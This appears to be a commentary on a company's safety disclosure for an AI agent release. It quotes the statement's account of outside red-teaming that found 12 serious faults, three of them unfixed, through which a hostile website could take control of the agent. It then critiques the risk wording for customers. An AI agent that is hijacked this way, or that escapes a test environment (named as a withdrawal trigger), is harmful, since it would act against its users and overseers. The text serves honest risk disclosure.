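> Six testers from an outside group, who were free to publish all their findings, spent four weeks with the version we are releasing. They tried to make it help with computer break-ins and act against its instructions, and found 12 serious faults. We have fixed nine, and the testers have confirmed the repairs. The other three could let a hostile website take control of the agent, so we advise against leaving it alone with your email or bank account. Nobody has tested the agent's medical or legal advice, or how it behaves on tasks that last longer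 than a day. The testers and our own staff think it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because it still fails at several things a catastrophe would require. We cannot yet show that it would never try. We will withdraw this judgment if the agent passes any of the five ability tests listed on our website, or if it breaks out of a test environment.

A customer who reads why a catastrophe is unlikely will not credit the safeguards for safety that comes from the agent's limitations, a mistake that the phrase "low risk" invites. Journalists can use the conditions for withdrawing the judgment to see what to watch for when the next version arrives. "Very unlikely" is the weakest phrase in the statement because readers interpret it so differently. If the testers can defend a numerical range, even a wide one, the company should publish it.

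Most customers won't read three paragraphs, but the screen where they turn on the agent has room for two sentences: "Outside testers found 12 serious faults, and three remain. Do not leave the agent alone with your email or bank account." The company could test both versions by asking readers how many serious faults remain, why a catastrophe is unlikely, and what they would let the agent do unsupervised. If many readers say the safeguards make a catastrophe impossible, or would still let the agent use their bank account unsupervised, the wording needs more work.
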